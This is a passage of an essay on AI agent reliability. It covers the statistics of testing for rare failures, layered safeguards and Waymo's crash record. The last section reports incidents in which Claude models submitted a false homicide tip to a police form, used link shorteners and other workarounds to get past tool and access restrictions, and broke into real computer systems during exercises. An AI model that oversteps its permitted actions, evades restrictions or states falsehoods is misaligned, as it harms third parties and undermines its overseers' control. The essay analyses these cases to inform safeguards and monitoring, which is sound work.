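| The bank holds each payment for a day while software compares it with the order | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A manager calls the supplier before any payment to a new account | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |

The agent now needs to be right only 99.5% of the time instead of 99.998%. These miss rates are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A convincing fake invoice with a matching fake order might get past the first two safeguards.

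The one-day hold keeps a payment reversible while the firm has time to notice an error. The agents in Rahman and colleagues' study had no such time when they deleted files.

Stopping is another safeguard, but only where it is safe. A train can halt and a driverless car can usually pull over, but an airliner has to keep flying. An agent preparing a tax return can stop and ask for help, as long as someone answers before the deadline.

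Nuclear plants have a separate emergency shutdown system, which engineers judge by how often it fails when needed, because it is idle the rest of the time. Suppose the reactor's main controls fail once every ten years, or about every 88,000 hours, and the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 emergencies. The plant would then have an accident about once in 10,000 years, even though neither system comes close to the aviation standard.

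People are the usual fallback, but they are bad at waiting for rare events. A clerk who approves 200 payments a day would see about one error a year from an agent that is wrong once in 50,000 payments, and would probably stop reading each payment carefully within months. The same problem occurs in partially automated cars, where the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotonous supervision tires drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Human fallback works better when the system can stop safely and wait for a person.

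Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as those of a junior employee, while restricting its access "as if it were an untrusted service account", meaning a login that software uses. Separate software, which the agent can't switch off, should compare every outside action with what the task authorizes. Depending on the danger, it could record the action, pause the agent, ask a person to confirm, or cut the agent off. They would keep irreversible actions subject to such checks until the controls had been shown to work in real use.

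### What a flawless test shows

Suppose an agent handles n test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred flawless cases therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. The table gives the number of flawless cases needed for several other limits.

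| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs nearly 60% more cases to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that the cases resemble the real work and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester detects only half of the failures, n cases with no detected failures give a limit of 6/n. Repeating the same case doesn't help much, since agents often get the same result every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's repeated runs.

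For many office jobs, running enough tests is feasible. A firm with records of 150,000 past payments could run an agent on all of them in a simulation and compare its output with what the accountants did. The firm would first have to correct the accountants' mistakes, because if the agent is allowed at most one error in 50,000 payments, even a few wrong entries would distort the result.

### Failure rates too low to measure

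Aircraft controls are much harder to test. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

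As programmers remove bugs from a program, each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last and so takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to predict programs' final reliability from how quickly they improved with each repair. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed.

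Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same diminishing returns in tests of a military command system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault hardly improves a program, but a program with thousands of them can still fail every year.

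They also calculated what someone with no prior opinion should expect from a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer with no other reason to trust a system, the chance of a flawless year after one flawless year is one half. To be 99% sure of a flawless month, that observer would need to have seen 99 flawless months, which is more than eight years. An observer with good independent reasons to trust the system could be satisfied sooner, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test.

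Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive input. A flight control program may receive ten inputs a second, while some programs receive one a month. If a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time for the monthly program falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. The two warn that such systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time. Still, many agents do infrequent work. A payroll agent that runs once a month could go through centuries of simulated payrolls in a week, if its developer could make the simulations realistic.

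None of this shows that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that American telephone exchanges, which ran complex programs, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They conclude that nobody could have confirmed such reliability before the exchanges had been in service for a long time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

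These papers are about programs that people wrote, so the problem isn't peculiar to statistical models. Developers of ordinary software can offer some further evidence by keeping a design simple, changing only a little of a trusted predecessor, or proving that the program follows its specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought all such evidence fell well short for the most critical systems. A language model's developer has even less of it, because nobody can yet read billions of fitted numbers as an engineer reads a program.

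### When old evidence stops counting

A test result describes one system in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, which fail much more often at some sites than at others because people use them differently. An agent that has handled refunds without trouble for a year may meet new kinds of fraud in the second year.

Updates to the model cause a similar problem. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and nobody can set a limit on how much worse in advance. A developer might answer that its last ten updates all went well. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument too. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n successes in a row, the probability that the next attempt also succeeds is

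(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten good updates, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will be good, and so about an 8% chance that it will be bad. A firm could reasonably accept that risk for an agent that writes drafts, but not for one that controls a reactor.

Frequent updates also limit what a firm can learn from experience. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a month and the firm replaces the underlying model every four months. Each version makes at most 4,000 payments, so even a flawless record can't rule out a failure rate below 3/4,000, or about one in 1,300. The agent might fail a hundred times less often than that, but its record would look the same. To gather more evidence, the firm could keep each model for longer, test new ones on past payments, or pool its records with those of other firms that use the same model.

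Pan and colleagues suggest treating each update as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after. This requires counting both failures and exposure, such as hours worked or payments made. Collections of AI incidents usually don't record exposure, so they can show how agents fail but not how often.

### Driverless cars

The longest public record of an AI system acting alone in an open environment comes from driverless cars, which rely heavily on machine learning to recognize objects and predict how they will move. Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked in 2016 how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were reliable. At the time, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives

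3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

That is the RAND figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports for a fleet with no deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock said in Fortune (2016) that the most miles any developer had logged was about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them into service, at least for deaths and injuries.

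The engineering was also slow. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving, called it a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and Karpathy said that each further nine takes the same amount of work. The team gained two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

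If Karpathy is right, reliability keeps improving at a steady pace, which contradicts the idea of a ceiling but also means that a system that impresses in a demonstration may still be far from reliable. METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete would give them roughly one more nine of reliability a year (from 90% to 99%, for example) on tasks of a fixed length, if the risk of failure per minute of work were constant. Each nine takes ten times as many test cases to confirm as the last, so the work of testing grows faster than the work of improvement Karpathy describes.

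### Waymo's record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

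| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car or the human driver's car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. On the last measure, Waymo had about 3 crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. Its advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of its injury crashes and were 48% less common than they would have been with human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common.

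Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal law requires. The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. An earlier version of the comparison passed peer review as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

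A company's study of its own product needs outside confirmation, and IIHS provided some in July 2026. Its researchers used federal reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

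The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco had one of the best results, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they counted different crashes over different periods, but the gap suggests that the choice of benchmark matters a lot in San Francisco.

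IIHS also criticized the data. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The researchers discarded hundreds of duplicate reports and had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. IIHS doesn't consider the reporting system good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

Waymo's early safety figures were much weaker evidence than they sounded. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, but at 0.41 crashes per million miles, that result rested on about three crashes. It turned out to be roughly right. The current figure for serious injuries also rests on about three Waymo crashes, but 58 were expected, and chance could hardly explain that difference.

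The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. RAND's estimate assumed that the cars would kill nobody, and Waymo's table doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would barely be enough to show that the cars did no worse than the national average, which includes rural roads and freeways. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they drove for about 18 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the 3/n rule would only establish an upper limit of one failure in 6 million hours, far above aviation's one in a billion.

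### What the averages leave out

Cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it at an awkward angle. Both cars' software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and Waymo issued a recall to fix it. In December 2025, Waymo issued another recall because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district had reported new violations after Waymo's first attempted fix. A low crash rate didn't reveal this fault, because a car can pass many stopped buses without hitting a child.

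Waymo's cars also depend on people. A car that can't interpret a situation sends a question to a remote worker, who supplies information but doesn't steer. This works well if requests come at random, but it can fail when a single event makes hundreds of cars send them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars sat still in the road and added to the congestion.

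The comparison covers ordinary streets in and around five cities, none of which gets much snow. Waymo operates at what the industry calls Level 4, where the car needs no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, and IIHS says no such car exists. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because it has no estimate of how many miles they drive. The comparison supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the present mix of drivers on those streets, but not that they are safer than a good driver.

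Even so, the record is strong evidence that an approximate model can act safely in a complex environment. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are unpredictable in the way Landgrebe and Smith had in mind, and Waymo's cars drive among them without an exact model of any of them. The cars observe the road many times a second and correct their course, as the boat in the channel did.

Driverless cars are weaker evidence about a general agent. A driverless car has one job, and its designers know what counts as a failure and which measurements matter. It can nearly always slow down, and other people quickly notice a crash. A general agent would have to be reliable at jobs whose dangers nobody had listed in advance. Waymo also took eleven years to go from its first project to a public service in one city. If every job needed that much separate work, a company might automate many jobs without building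 a general intelligence.

### Agents that misjudge what they may do

In 2026, general agents caused several incidents that a driverless car's designers would hardly have had to consider. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
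- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page contained no description, and Claude had seen nobody. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts,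 entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions".

The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, almost twelve weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

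The agent had performed well by the usual measures. It found a form, understood its purpose and filled it in with suitable text. A test that checked only whether it had completed an example task on the page would have counted the run as a success. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their definition of failure includes dishonest and unauthorized actions. They distinguish four levels of failure in an AI system: its components, the loop in which it acts and checks its work, its conduct, and the organization around it. The false tip was mainly a failure of conduct, and the long delay was a failure of the organization.

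Anthropic says that most of the actions it reported were forms of persistence, in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is normally useful, since an agent that gave up at the first error message would finish very little. But it undermines safeguards that depend on an agent stopping when it should. Greater skill doesn't solve this and could make it worse, because a more capable agent will find more ways around a restriction.

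More serious incidents had come to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The wrong information doesn't fully excuse them, because when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise and sometimes tried to stop.

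These incidents also show that such failures are hard to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

For autonomy, the rate that matters is how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, and nobody has published the number of opportunities. Four incidents in 481 million runs is one per 120 million, but most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to attack a real system. Three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, is closer to a useful rate, though that search may also have included many runs without internet access.

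Premise 2 doesn't describe failures like these well, because they didn't come from small random errors accumulating over a long task, and making each step more accurate wouldn't have prevented them. Ten copies of an agent with the same training and the same gap in their instructions may all make the same misjudgment, so a vote among them offers little protection. The incidents support the weak claim that current agents aren't ready to work unsupervised wherever they could do harm.

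Part of the remedy is to list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. In an open environment, any list of forbidden actions will have gaps, and Anthropic's instructions for the web task listed several dangerous actions but omitted one. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default and allowing only approved destinations. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

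Such restrictions reduce autonomy as well as risk. An agent that needs approval before submitting any form could not have sent the false tip on its own, but it also couldn't book a flight on its own.
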